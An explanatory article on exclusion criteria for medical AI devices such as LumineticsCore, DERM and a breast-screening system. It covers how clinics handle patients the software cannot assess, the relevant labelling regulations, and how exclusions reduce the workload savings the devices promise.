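# Exclusion criteria for medical AI devices and the care of patients the devices cannot assess

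## What a medical AI device can and cannot assess

A medical AI device is software that analyses clinical data, most often an image, and returns a finding relevant to a patient's care. Its manufacturer builds and tests it for particular patients and inputs. The device's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what it is for, which patients and inputs it can be used on, and who may use it. This statement appears in the instructions for use, a document supplied with the device that also covers its exclusions, warnings and operation. An exclusion criterion is a stated feature of a patient, body site, image or piece of equipment that rules out using the device. Patients who meet an exclusion criterion still come to the clinic and need care.

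Suppose a man with diabetes has a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. He goes to a clinic that uses LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) for a routine check for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, an operator sends two photographs of each eye to a server, where software returns information on the image quality and on whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. The camera photographs the retina through the clouded lens, so the image may be too hazy to use.

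A woman has a suspicious mole on the sole of her foot, and her GP refers her to a service that uses DERM. This software analyses photographs of a skin lesion, either ordinary ones or close-ups taken through a special lens (a dermoscope), and returns a suspected diagnosis such as "possible melanoma" or "benign". The manufacturer's *Instructions for Use* (Skin Analytics, 2026) lists soles among the sites where clinics should not use it.

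Two people read each mammogram in the British breast screening programme. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that could replace the second reader. The system analyses four X-ray images, two of each breast, classifies the mammogram as normal or abnormal, and draws boxes around suspicious areas. Breast implants are outside its scope. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) explains that implants block far more of the X-ray beam than breast tissue does, so they appear as white areas that can hide much of the image, and that the mammography machine tends to compress the breast less when an implant is present.

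Even when a patient fits the intended use, the device answers only a narrow question. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* states that LumineticsCore does not screen for other eye diseases, including glaucoma. Skin Analytics gives a similar warning about rare skin cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which is not a label DERM can return. A "negative" or "benign" result therefore does not rule out these diseases.

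### Four reasons for having no valid answer

A patient can have no AI result that anyone should rely on because the instructions for use exclude them, the input is unusable, the software abstains, or the software never ran. A clinic that records all four situations as "no result" will mishandle some cases, because the remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another.

When an exclusion applies, the software may well still produce an answer. DERM checks that an image shows skin, is of the expected type, and is neither too dark nor too blurred. The clinic's own system may record where on the body the lesion is, but Skin Analytics states that DERM does not use this information. Those checks would not stop a sharp, well-lit photograph of the mole on the sole, and DERM would give it a label that looked like any other. The case is out of scope whether or not anybody notices. A better photograph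 would not help the woman. She needs the human pathway, in which a clinician assesses patients whom the device does not, and somebody has to spot the exclusion in time to send her there. The woman with implants is in the same position at every screening round for as long as she has them, and Warren and colleagues note that mammograms outside the software's scope would still need two human readers.

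An unusable input is a problem with the image that a new image may solve. An ungradable image is too poor for anyone to judge the finding in question, though software and human graders may classify different images as ungradable. When DERM rejects a photograph, it returns "Case suitability checks failed" with a reason for each image, and staff can switch on the dermoscope's light or hold the camera still and try again. In the eye clinic, drops that widen the pupil may help. However, Skin Analytics acknowledges that a lesion on the ear or over a bony prominence may never yield an image that DERM accepts. Digital Diagnostics tells clinics to retest or refer at once whenever there is no result. It adds that a patient who still has no result after dilating drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another abnormality, such as cataract, so a failed photograph can itself be a reason to see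 an eye specialist.

Abstention comes later in the process, when the device has accepted and analysed the image but gives no answer because its confidence is too low. In the Google system, each suspicious area gets a score, the highest score is used for the whole case, and a cut-off called the operating point determines whether the case counts as abnormal. Readers never see the score, so they cannot tell a case that just missed the cut-off from one that scored far below it. One simple way to add abstention would be to set a second cut-off and have the device return "uncertain" for scores between the two.

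DERM's published list of outputs does not include an abstention. Its labels do contain the words "possible" and "probable", which Skin Analytics assigns by lesion type. "Probable" goes to the types for which more than 30% of positive labels prove correct. A reader could easily mistake these words for degrees of confidence about the lesion in the photograph. When a device with a fixed algorithm does abstain, resubmitting the same image will generally produce the same abstention. The patient then needs a clinician's opinion, and the clinician ought to know that the case was borderline for the software, because recording an abstention as a negative gives reassurance when the result was uncertain.

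Sometimes a result is missing because the software never ran. The connection dropped, nobody pressed the submit button, or the link between the clinic's system and the device failed. The missing result then gives no information about the patient, who may be suitable for the device. Staff can fix the fault and run the analysis. If DERM is unavailable, they can use ordinary teledermatology or a face-to-face appointment, as Skin Analytics advises. This failure is dangerous because it may produce no alert. A rejected image comes with an error message, but if an image never left the clinic, someone has to notice that the result is missing.

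Two of these reasons can overlap, as they do for the man with the cataract. Digital Diagnostics excludes anyone who reports blurred vision, and cataracts blur vision. If he mentions it, he should go to an eye specialist, however good his photograph might be. If nobody asks, he will be photographed, and the only sign of a problem may be an unusable image. Staff who see only the error message may then dilate his pupils and retake the picture until the software accepts one. That is the right procedure for a bad photograph, but here it produces a result for a patient whom the instructions exclude.

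### Autonomous and assistive use

How much harm an unnoticed exclusion does depends on how the device's output is used. In autonomous use, the output can decide a patient's next step without a clinician reviewing the case, while in assistive use a clinician reviews the case and treats the output as one piece of information among others. Transpara, a breast-imaging product, is an assistive device. Its entry in the US medical device database AccessGUDID, *Transpara (08720387058051)*, lists its intended use as a "concurrent reading aid" for physicians, who should not base decisions about a patient solely on it.

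LumineticsCore, by contrast, was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result when the FDA authorised it in 2018 under its old name, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. If the images were good enough, the software returned either an instruction to refer the patient or a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, asks physicians to review results and advise patients on referral. But a family doctor who does not read retinal photographs has little means of checking the result, so having a doctor in the room does not make the use assistive.

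DERM can be used autonomously or assistively. Its maker, Skin Analytics, allows its output to trigger instructions to patients "without any review from a human clinician", but also lets clinics require a human second reader. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technologies, describes the automated version. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway and receives the result with advice on when to seek help again. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. NICE also asks for a professional to review the case whenever the patient has black or brown skin, so a service may use DERM autonomously for one patient and assistively for the next.

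The American Medical Association (AMA) places an "augmentative" category between assistive and autonomous in its *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to classifying AI services that it revised in May 2026. An earlier version, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, also divided autonomous AI into levels. At the lowest level, nothing happens until a clinician acts on the output. At the highest, the software starts the patient's management, and a clinician must act to contest it.

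Breast screening shows that whether a device is autonomous depends more on how a service uses it than on the product's label. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists three ways to use the software: as an independent second reader, for triage, and to add marks that both radiologists see as they read. When the software is the second reader, a human still examines every mammogram, so this is not autonomous use as defined above, even though the software's "normal" replaces a second person's opinion. Whether triage is autonomous depends on whether a human still reads the low-scoring mammograms.

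Suppose DERM labels the mole on the sole benign, but it is a melanoma. In assistive use, a dermatologist opens the case, sees from the record that the lesion is on a sole, and disregards the label. In autonomous use, the woman gets a letter discharging her from the urgent pathway. A dermatologist would still have reviewed a harmless mole that DERM wrongly called suspicious. Under autonomous use, dermatologists therefore review the mistakes on excluded lesions that cause needless worry, but not those that delay a cancer diagnosis. Human review can fail too, because a reviewer who sees only a close-up, with no note of the body site, may not realise that the instructions exclude the lesion.

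### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of a group who have the disease, so it depends on the group, not the device. Here, "the disease" means whatever the device targets. For LumineticsCore, a person with only mild retinopathy counts as not having it.

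Suppose a device assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The figures are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Device clears | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 10%, sensitivity is 90% (90 of 100), and specificity is 80% (720 of 900). The device clears 10 people who have the disease (false negatives) and flags 180 healthy people (false positives). Of the 270 people it flags, one in three has the disease.

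If the same device is used on a group of 1,000 people in which only 10 have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 9 of the 10 and 198 of the 990 healthy people. Only one flagged person in 23 will then have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the operating point, the cut-off at which the device flags a patient. A lower cut-off catches more disease but flags more healthy people. Skin Analytics offers three settings for DERM and by default aims for 95% sensitivity for melanoma. Warren and colleagues expect the staff of a screening centre to agree the operating point before the Google system goes live there.

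A table of a device's diagnostic accuracy includes only patients for whom the device gave a result. It leaves out patients whose photographs failed and those whom a nurse sent elsewhere before the software ran.

### False accepts and false rejects

An entry check is any step, by a person or by software, that decides whether the device may analyse a case. Examples include a nurse's question about blurred vision and DERM's test for blurred images. An entry check makes a false accept when it lets through a case it should have stopped, such as the mole on the sole, and a false reject when it stops a case the device could have assessed. Skin Analytics acknowledges that DERM sometimes rejects a suitable image as "too dark" or "too blurry" because its detectors are slightly less than 100% accurate, and advises users to retake the picture and resubmit it.

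These errors are easy to confuse with false positives and false negatives, which are mistakes about whether the patient has the disease. A false accept occurs when the device assesses a patient it should not have assessed, even if its answer happens to be correct.

The man with the cataract may have noticed no blurring and have nothing else in his history that excludes him. The software measures the clarity of his hazy photograph and compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is lenient, the software accepts the image. When the haze hides small haemorrhages on the retina, the result may then be negative, and the clinic may tell him to come back in a year. A strict threshold rejects the image, but if the haze was slight enough for the software to read the retina through it, he has needlessly gone without a result and probably needs a second appointment.

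In a hypothetical group of 100 patients like him, the software could read 60 of the photographs despite the haze and could not read the other 40. A lenient check passes 57 of the readable photographs and 12 of the unreadable ones, which makes 3 false rejects and 12 false accepts. If the clinic tightens the threshold, the check passes 45 of the readable photographs and 2 of the unreadable ones, which makes 15 false rejects and 2 false accepts. Ten fewer patients then get a result from an unreadable photograph, but 12 more lose a result they could have had.

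Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on what happens after referral. If an eye clinic sees the 15 promptly, they lose some time. If referrals often fail to lead to an appointment, some of the 15 may have retinopathy that the device would have found and that now goes untreated. Dilating the pupils before taking the photograph may reduce both kinds of error because it can improve the picture, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

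A stricter threshold helps only with the fault that the check measures. Tightening DERM's blur test would not help with a mole on the sole of the foot, where the photograph is sharp and the problem is the body site. It would also reject more lesions that DERM could have assessed.

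## Deciding and writing the exclusion list

Nobody will stop the mole on the sole from being photographed unless the clinic knows that DERM's manufacturer excludes soles. Manufacturers decide most exclusions before they sell a device, and clinics can add their own. The lists rarely give reasons, although knowing the reason helps a clinic decide how to treat a borderline patient and judge whether a later version of the device might drop the exclusion. Here, a reason is "stated" if the manufacturer or a regulator gives it, and "inferred" if it is deduced from how the company tested the device, from anatomy, or from how the software works.

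### The LumineticsCore list

Digital Diagnostics lists the exclusions for its device under three headings. The indications limit the device to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. The contraindications cover symptoms, pregnancy, certain eye diseases and past treatments. The warnings list unsuitable types of image. A clinic that copies only the contraindications onto its checklist will accept some patients it should exclude. For example, a man diagnosed with mild retinopathy three years ago falls outside the indications, but the contraindications don't rule him out because they name only more serious disease.

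The company gives no reason for the age limit. The likely reason is a lack of evidence, since *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on people aged 22 to 84. The retina doesn't change at 22, so the exact number probably comes from US device law, which treats patients under 22 as paediatric.

In its 2018 announcement, which R&D World reprinted, the FDA explained that the device is not intended to evaluate rapidly progressing retinopathy, and that retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. A pregnant woman could get a correct negative result from a readable photograph, follow the advice to come back in 12 months, and lose sight in the meantime.

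Digital Diagnostics says patients who report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct are excluded because they need to see an eye specialist straight away. This reason would hold even if the software never made a mistake, because the device looks for only one disease and floaters can be a sign of a detached retina.

The company does not explain why it excludes people with known macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), severe or proliferative retinopathy, radiation retinopathy or a blocked retinal vein. Presumably these patients already need a specialist, so they don't need a test to determine whether to refer them. Radiation damage and blocked veins also cause haemorrhages that resemble those of diabetes, so the software could flag these patients for the wrong reason.

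Patients who have had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery are probably excluded because many already see a specialist and because their retinas may look unlike those the software was designed to assess. Abràmoff and colleagues describe separate detectors for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Laser scars are none of these, and injections can make a retina look healthier than the underlying disease would suggest. The pivotal trial excluded people who had had these treatments, so it did not measure the device's accuracy for them.

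Three further items are hypersensitivity to light, recent photodynamic therapy (a treatment that uses a light-activated drug), and use of medicines that cause photosensitivity. Digital Diagnostics lists these as contraindications to photographing the retina at all, so a service in which humans read the photographs would have to exclude the same people.

The remaining exclusion is any camera other than the NW400. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a US regulatory consultancy's copy of the FDA's summary, gives a minimum image size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which many cameras meet. But the company ran its trial with the NW400, and cameras differ in colour, sharpness and width of view. Other models are presumably excluded because the company has not shown that they work as well, though they might.

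Cataract is not on the exclusion list, although it was common among the failures in the trial. Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 120 had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess. The researchers could fully analyse 85 of them. A blanket exclusion would have denied those 85 a usable result, and the trial found no significant effect of lens status on sensitivity or specificity. Relying on the image-quality check instead of excluding patients with cataract therefore looks sensible, provided the check works and staff ask about blurred vision first.

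### The DERM list

Skin Analytics puts most of DERM's exclusions under the heading "Limitations of Use". The table takes these from the January 2026 instructions for version 5.0 and adds the equipment limit, which appears elsewhere in the same document.

| Exclusion | Likely reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 18 | Too little evidence in children | Inferred |
| Palms and soles | Ridged skin changes the pattern of pigment, and examples of cancer there are scarce | Inferred |
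| Under a nail | The nail hides most of the lesion | Inferred |
| Eyes and mucosal surfaces (moist linings such as the inside of the mouth) | The tissue looks unlike skin, and a dermoscope is hard to place there | Inferred |
| Open or ulcerated lesions | Blood and crust hide the structure, and the patient may need an examination anyway | Inferred |
| Previously biopsied lesions | Part of the lesion is gone and a scar has altered the rest | Inferred |
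| Lesions behind hair, tattoos or scars | The camera cannot see the lesion clearly | Stated in the patient edition |
| Lesions too large for the image | The software would judge only a part | Inferred |
| Rashes, infections and other concerns that are not cancer | DERM has no labels for them | Inferred |
| Monitoring treatment | DERM does not compare a lesion with its earlier state | Inferred |
| Staging a cancer | A surface photograph cannot show how far it has spread | Inferred |
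| Another person's skin | The result would enter the wrong record | Inferred |
| Unapproved phone or dermoscope | Performance is unpredictable | Stated |

Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use (For Patients)* (2026) gives one reason for the whole exclusion list: the device "may not give reliable results". That reason applies equally to a tattoo and a child, so it does not help much with a borderline case.

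Comparing rival products helps to separate exclusions based on anatomy from those based on limited evidence. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2023) describes Moleanalyzer pro, a system that analyses dermoscopic images of people of any age. It accepts lesions of 2 to 20 mm and excludes hair-covered skin, mucosa and eyes. DermaSensor, a US device that measures optical properties of the lesion, is for patients aged 40 and over. Innolitics lists hairy areas, mucosa, palms, soles and ears among DermaSensor's contraindications. All three products exclude hair and mucosa, which suggests a physical obstacle. One has no age limit, while the others start at 18 and 40. Differences between children's and adults' skin cannot explain why a device would exclude a man of 35. The companies probably based their age limits on the patients they had tested or the market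 they had in mind.

Some of DERM's exclusions are also limits of photography in general. Experts told NICE that dermatologists who work remotely do not use photographs to assess palms, soles, the scalp or intimate areas, and that children go straight to a face-to-face appointment. If that holds locally, a remote dermatologist would not assess the woman's foot from a photograph either, so someone would need to examine it in person.

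The equipment limit has the best support. Skin Analytics' *What do we mean by hardware?* explains that the company trained and tested DERM on certain equipment, and that its performance could be unpredictable on other equipment. A study of patients having a biopsy gives some support to this. Skin Analytics' instructions report that, with the same model of iPhone, DERM detected 97.5% of cancers through one dermoscope and 93.4% through another. At those rates, it would miss 25 and 66 of every 1,000 cancers, respectively. The instructions give no confidence intervals, so chance may account for part of the difference.

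### What would remove each exclusion

Sorting the items by reason shows which of them could go.

| Reason | Examples | What could remove the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Under 22 for LumineticsCore, under 18 for DERM | A study in the excluded group |
| Anatomy hidden or altered | Laser scars, nails, tattoos | A different view or type of examination |
| The patient needs a full examination anyway | Visual symptoms, pregnancy, known severe retinopathy | Usually nothing, however accurate the software becomes |
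| Equipment not validated | Other retinal cameras, other phones | Tests with the new equipment |
| Design limit of the model | Rashes, monitoring treatment | A new model with different outputs |

Some items belong in two rows. Palms and soles have unusual skin, but a manufacturer could collect enough images of it to train and test a model. More images would not help with nails, because a nail blocks the view of what is under it.

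Exclusions for lack of evidence tend to persist. A company leaves a group out of its trial and then out of the label, so routine use produces no data that could support including the group later. NICE noted that excluding people from a pathway that could benefit them may be an ethical problem. The opposite mistake is to include an unstudied group because nobody has found a problem in it.

### How implants change the input

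A breast implant shows up on a mammogram as a white area that can hide a tumour. It also weakens the compression, which leaves the tissue thicker, so more structures overlap in the image and more scattered radiation lowers the contrast.

Implants also make exposure harder to set. Many mammography machines measure how much radiation gets through the breast and adjust the dose to match. If an implant lies over the sensor, the machine may overcompensate, so the radiographer often sets the exposure by hand. The visible tissue can then differ in brightness and contrast from the tissue in the software's training images.

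Radiographers often take extra "implant-displaced" views, pushing the implant back against the chest wall and drawing the tissue forward, so a complete examination may have eight images instead of four. The Google system in the British study takes four images. If it received the standard views, it would miss tissue behind the implant. The displaced views show more tissue, but the breast has an unusual shape in them, and part of the implant may still be visible at the edge.

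Finally, the body forms a capsule of scar tissue around an implant. The capsule can fold or collect calcium, and calcium deposits are among the signs of early breast cancer. Software could therefore miss a cancer behind the implant and raise a false alarm at the implant's border in the same woman. A manufacturer can learn how often either happens only by testing the software on women with implants. More training images might eliminate the false alarms but would not reveal tissue that the X-rays never showed. A human reader cannot see that tissue either, but can recognise that it is hidden and ask for another view or an ultrasound scan.

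A pacemaker causes a different problem for software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Tempus ECG-AF, which the FDA cleared in 2024, looks in an ECG for signs that a patient may develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, within a year. Its indications limit it to people aged 65 or over who have no pacemaker, no record of atrial fibrillation and no heart surgery in the preceding 30 days. Pacemakers are probably excluded because part of the signal then comes from the implant instead of the heart. The implant's pulses appear as spikes on the trace, and a heartbeat that it triggers may spread through the muscle by an abnormal route.

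Other implants do not cause this harm. Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens with a clear artificial one, and Abràmoff and colleagues grouped people who had these artificial lenses with people whose natural lenses were clear. A criterion that excluded "any implant in the eye" would rule out people whose photographs had probably improved after the surgery.

### Between included and excluded

A manufacturer can advise caution for a group of patients instead of excluding them. Skin Analytics, for example, does not exclude people with dark skin from DERM, but advises clinics to use the device "with caution" on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, the two darkest on a six-point scale of how skin reacts to the sun. The company's stated reason is that it has evaluated DERM mostly on types I to IV, given how often skin cancer occurs in the general population.

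An instruction to use DERM "with caution" does not specify what to do. A dermatologist using DERM as an aid can give its label less weight, but when DERM is used autonomously, there is no clinician to make that adjustment.

By contrast, a clinic can carry out and audit the professional review that NICE requires for patients with black or brown skin. This requirement is part of a three-year period in which the NHS may use DERM while the company gathers more evidence. NICE found that limited data suggested autonomous DERM was accurate in these patients too, but it wanted more data before it could be certain that the software did not miss cancers or raise false alarms in them.

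The advantage of this middle course is that DERM still analyses the images, so evidence can accumulate while a professional checks for its mistakes. An outright exclusion would protect patients just as well but would not add to the limited evidence. The disadvantage is that patients with black or brown skin may wait longer for reassurance than white patients with similar moles, although they also get a human check that the white patients do not.

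Many people with Fitzpatrick type IV skin would call it brown, so NICE's condition may apply to them even though the manufacturer's caution does not. An NHS clinic that uses only the Fitzpatrick scale to decide who needs review could therefore skip reviews that NICE requires. Clinics should decide in advance how staff will record skin colour, and should send doubtful cases for review.

DERM's instructions contain another intermediate grade, which lets a clinic submit ordinary photographs without a dermoscopic image only if the patient has no access to dermoscopy or the lesion is too large for the dermoscope. Skin Analytics reports that DERM cleared 51.1% of benign lesions from ordinary photographs alone, against 77.5% from dermoscopic images, which means about 489 false alarms per 1,000 benign lesions instead of 225. Its sensitivity for melanoma was about the same in both modes. The company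 has not published these data, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. If the comparison is right, the restriction spares patients needless referrals and still gives an answer to those who would otherwise have none.

### What a vague criterion costs

DERM excludes lesions "obscured by hair". One nurse may apply this to any lesion with a hair across it, and another only when hair hides the border. In a hypothetical clinic of 1,000 patients with one lesion each, hair might cross 200 lesions and hide part of the border in 20 of them. The first nurse would send 200 patients to a clinician and the second would send 20, so whether DERM assessed the other 180 would depend on which nurse was on duty. The clinic could not tell which nurse was wrong, because the criterion does not define "obscured".

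The patient edition of the instructions is clearer here. It excludes lesions under "thick hair" that makes them difficult to see, and it specifies body sites that the professional edition for version 5.0 leaves to interpretation. "Palms" include the fingers and "soles" include the toes. Instead of "mucosal surfaces", the patient edition lists the lips, the inside of the mouth and nose, and the genitals. This list is also broader, because much genital skin is not mucosa. A clinic that used only the professional list could submit a lesion that Skin Analytics tells patients not to photograph.

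Plain wording matters more now that version 5.1 allows patients to use DERM as a self-check tool, because the person applying the exclusion list may have no medical training.

A vague criterion can also exclude far more patients than anyone intended. Digital Diagnostics excludes patients who take medication that causes photosensitivity, but doesn't name any drugs. Some common antibiotics can cause it, and so can thiazide diuretics, which many people with diabetes take for high blood pressure. A nurse who applied the criterion literally would turn away many patients, while a nurse who had never heard of the side effect wouldn't apply it at all. The clinic needs a list of drugs from the manufacturer or a pharmacist.

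A workable criterion describes something the person at the desk or camera can see or ask about, and includes instructions for when they are unsure. For example, "Obscured by hair" could become "If any part of the lesion's edge is still hidden after you have moved the hair aside, or you cannot tell, do not submit the image." Skin Analytics and the healthcare organisation must both approve a pathway before DERM goes into use. That is a good time to agree on such wording, because a clinic that interprets the list on its own may make it looser than the manufacturer meant.

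Clinics can add exclusions to the list for their own reasons. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Teledermatology service exclusions* directs patients to a face-to-face clinic if their GP has referred more than two lesions or if they need help moving around or using the toilet. These rules concern the photography clinic, and keeping them separate from DERM's exclusions prevents confusion when either set changes.

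### What regulators require on the label

US rules for prescription devices require labelling to give the indications and any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. The FDA's general labelling guidance reserves "contraindication" for situations in which the risk of using a device clearly outweighs any possible benefit. This helps explain why Digital Diagnostics lists pregnancy as a contraindication but puts the age limit in the indications, since a lack of evidence about 21-year-olds does not prove that the device would harm them.

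Special controls add requirements for a particular type of device. Those for retinal diagnostic software are in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As reproduced by Innolitics, they require the labelling to describe how to obtain good images, which type of image the software uses, and what can reduce image quality. The labelling must also warn users not to screen for other diseases, summarise the device's performance with confidence intervals, and describe the patients and clinics in the study. The special controls do not themselves require a list of excluded patients, so a buyer has to compare the study's patients with their own.

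Section 892.2080, which covers radiology software that moves urgent scans up the queue, comes closer to requiring such a list. Manufacturers must describe the intended patient population, the compatible imaging equipment and the requirements for input images. They must also discuss situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level, such as when image quality is poor.

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers explain the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations, and suggests a "model card", a short standard summary, as one way to do so. The draft was published for comment and is not binding. Even a final guidance would normally contain only recommendations, so manufacturers should check the FDA's guidance database for the current version but look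 to the regulations for their legal duties.

Section 23.4 of Annex I to the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions for use to specify its indications, contraindications, target patient groups and intended users. The instructions must also include the device's performance characteristics, residual risks, warnings, precautions and limitations of use.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will add to this for high-risk systems, which include medical AI devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The instructions will have to cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and specifications for input data. Where appropriate, they will also have to give the system's performance for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters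 Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

None of these provisions makes a manufacturer give its reason for each exclusion. A hospital can still ask for it before signing a contract.

### Off-label use

Off-label use means using a device outside the indications on its label. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets practitioners use a legally marketed device off-label for their own patients, but the manufacturer may not promote that use. A doctor in a remote clinic might run LumineticsCore on a pregnant woman because the nearest eye specialist has no appointments for two months. The doctor can record the decision, keep her appointment with the specialist, and tell her that a negative result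 will not replace the specialist's examination.

If nobody checks the body site and an autonomous pathway analyses the mole on the woman's sole, that use is also outside the label, but no practitioner has weighed the risk for her. The freedom US law gives to clinical judgement is therefore a poor defence.

Responsibility can also shift. Skin Analytics says that users would be liable if DERM underperformed on unapproved hardware, though a court might divide the blame differently. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital with a standing policy of using DERM on soles would run a greater legal risk than a doctor who made one documented exception. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 of that Act will also require organisations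 to take measures to ensure that they use these systems according to the instructions.

### How a manufacturer removes an exclusion

To widen a device's use lawfully, a manufacturer has to test it on the excluded patients or equipment, obtain any authorisation the change needs, and then amend the label. In the United States, a change needs a new 510(k), the FDA's usual clearance for moderate-risk devices, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change to the intended use. For example, Ophthalmology Times' *Eyenuk CEO and founder gives insight into FDA clearance of additional camera* (2023) reports that Eyenuk gained clearance to use EyeArt, another system that detects diabetic retinopathy, with an additional camera, the Topcon NW400.

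Manufacturers can also agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the change, how the company will test it and what result it must reach. If the test succeeds, the company can make the change without a new submission. Such a plan is better suited to adding a camera than to adding a disease, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to these plans in 12 of the 86 records for AI devices the FDA authorised that quarter. Twelve of the clearances were Special 510(k)s, a shorter route for changes to a manufacturer's own device, and some of those changed the patient population. So an exclusion in a two-year-old copy of a label may no longer apply.

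DERM's list has already changed in this way. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2023) excluded non-dermoscopic images and lesions that did not fit within the dermoscope. The 2025 edition still limited the device to dermoscopic images. Version 5.0 accepts ordinary photographs, after the company tested it on a large set of real cases, so a large lesion excluded in 2023 can now qualify. Palms, soles and nails have stayed on the list.

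The list of approved equipment has also grown. In January 2025 the company listed six combinations of phone and dermoscope. Skin Analytics' *Approved Hardware List* (2026) adds newer models such as the iPhone 13 Pro and iPhone 14, with a reference to the qualification evidence for each. A clinic that buys new phones before they are listed puts all its patients out of scope, whatever their moles look like.

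Clinics have to track changes in more than one document. Skin Analytics' *DERM medical device resources for healthcare organisations* gives a date of 27 May 2026 for the latest UK and EU instructions and 29 May 2026 for the hardware list. A local checklist should carry the version numbers of both, so that staff can see when the checklist is out of date. An exclusion stands until the manufacturer changes the label, even if a promising study has already appeared.

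## Counting the excluded patients and finding out who they are

A hospital with an up-to-date exclusion list still has to find out how many of its own patients the list rules out. It needs that number before it signs a contract, because a promised saving often applies only to patients the device can assess. Everyone else takes up as much of a clinician's time as before. The overall saving is therefore the saving among eligible patients multiplied by the share of patients who are eligible.

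### The sum for breast screening

Warren and colleagues used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They excluded 4,354 (8.7%) under the Google system's criteria because the centre had recalled the woman for a technical problem with her images, she had implants, or she had more or fewer than four images. They dropped another 44 because clinical information was insufficient or contradictory. The table shows how often a human has to read a mammogram from the other 49,956 women, including the 4,354 excluded under the system's criteria.

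| | Two human readers | Software as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| 45,602 eligible women | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| 4,354 excluded women | 8,708 | 8,708 |
| Total reads | 99,912 | 54,310 |

The software halves the reads for eligible women. Over all the women, it saves 45,602 reads out of 99,912, which is 46%.

Arbitration, the further review that settles whether to call a woman back for tests, adds more work than the exclusions do. With the software as second reader, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only when its two readers disagreed, and by 22% at the other centre, which arbitrated every proposed recall.

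Warren and colleagues report a 40% cut in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. The 1,834 extra arbitrations then take as much time as 9,170 reads, which leaves a net saving of 36,432 reads. The 40% is calculated from a starting total of 91,204 reads, which omits the arbitration the centres were already doing and all the reads for excluded women. Including both raises the starting total to the equivalent of 117,157 reads and reduces the saving to 31%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, included both when they simulated the same change at five British screening services, and found a saving of 32%.

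So a buyer who hears "half the reads" should plan for about a third of the reading time. Some staff may also save hours while others work more. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so a centre could free its radiographers and overload its radiologists.

### The sum for skin lesions

DERM excludes a larger share of cases. NICE reports that studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of their features or body site. In NHS use between April 2020 and November 2023, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. NICE's external assessors estimated that autonomous use could roughly halve referrals to a dermatologist, but only among eligible lesions.

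Suppose a service gets 10,000 referrals with one lesion each, and a dermatologist would otherwise see them all. If 2,500 are ineligible, they still go to the dermatologist. So do half of the other 7,500, which makes 6,250 in total. The saving is 37.5%, not 50%. The same sum for the other eligibility figures that NICE gives looks like this:

| Source of the figure | Ineligible | Still seen by a dermatologist | Saving |
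|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest study | 15.6% | 5,780 | 42.2% |
| Manufacturer's economic model | 19% | 5,950 | 40.5% |
| NHS use | 25% | 6,250 | 37.5% |
| Highest study | 27.4% | 6,370 | 36.3% |

The manufacturer's model was more optimistic than the manufacturer's own NHS data, but the difference lowers the saving by only three points. The saving depends more on how the service worked before DERM. Teledermatology, in which a dermatologist looks at photographs remotely, can assess many of the lesions that DERM cannot, and the manufacturer's model assumes that 90% of patients are eligible for teledermatology. A hospital that already runs a good teledermatology service may be clearing many patients without a face-to-face appointment, so its saving from DERM could be much smaller than any figure in the table.

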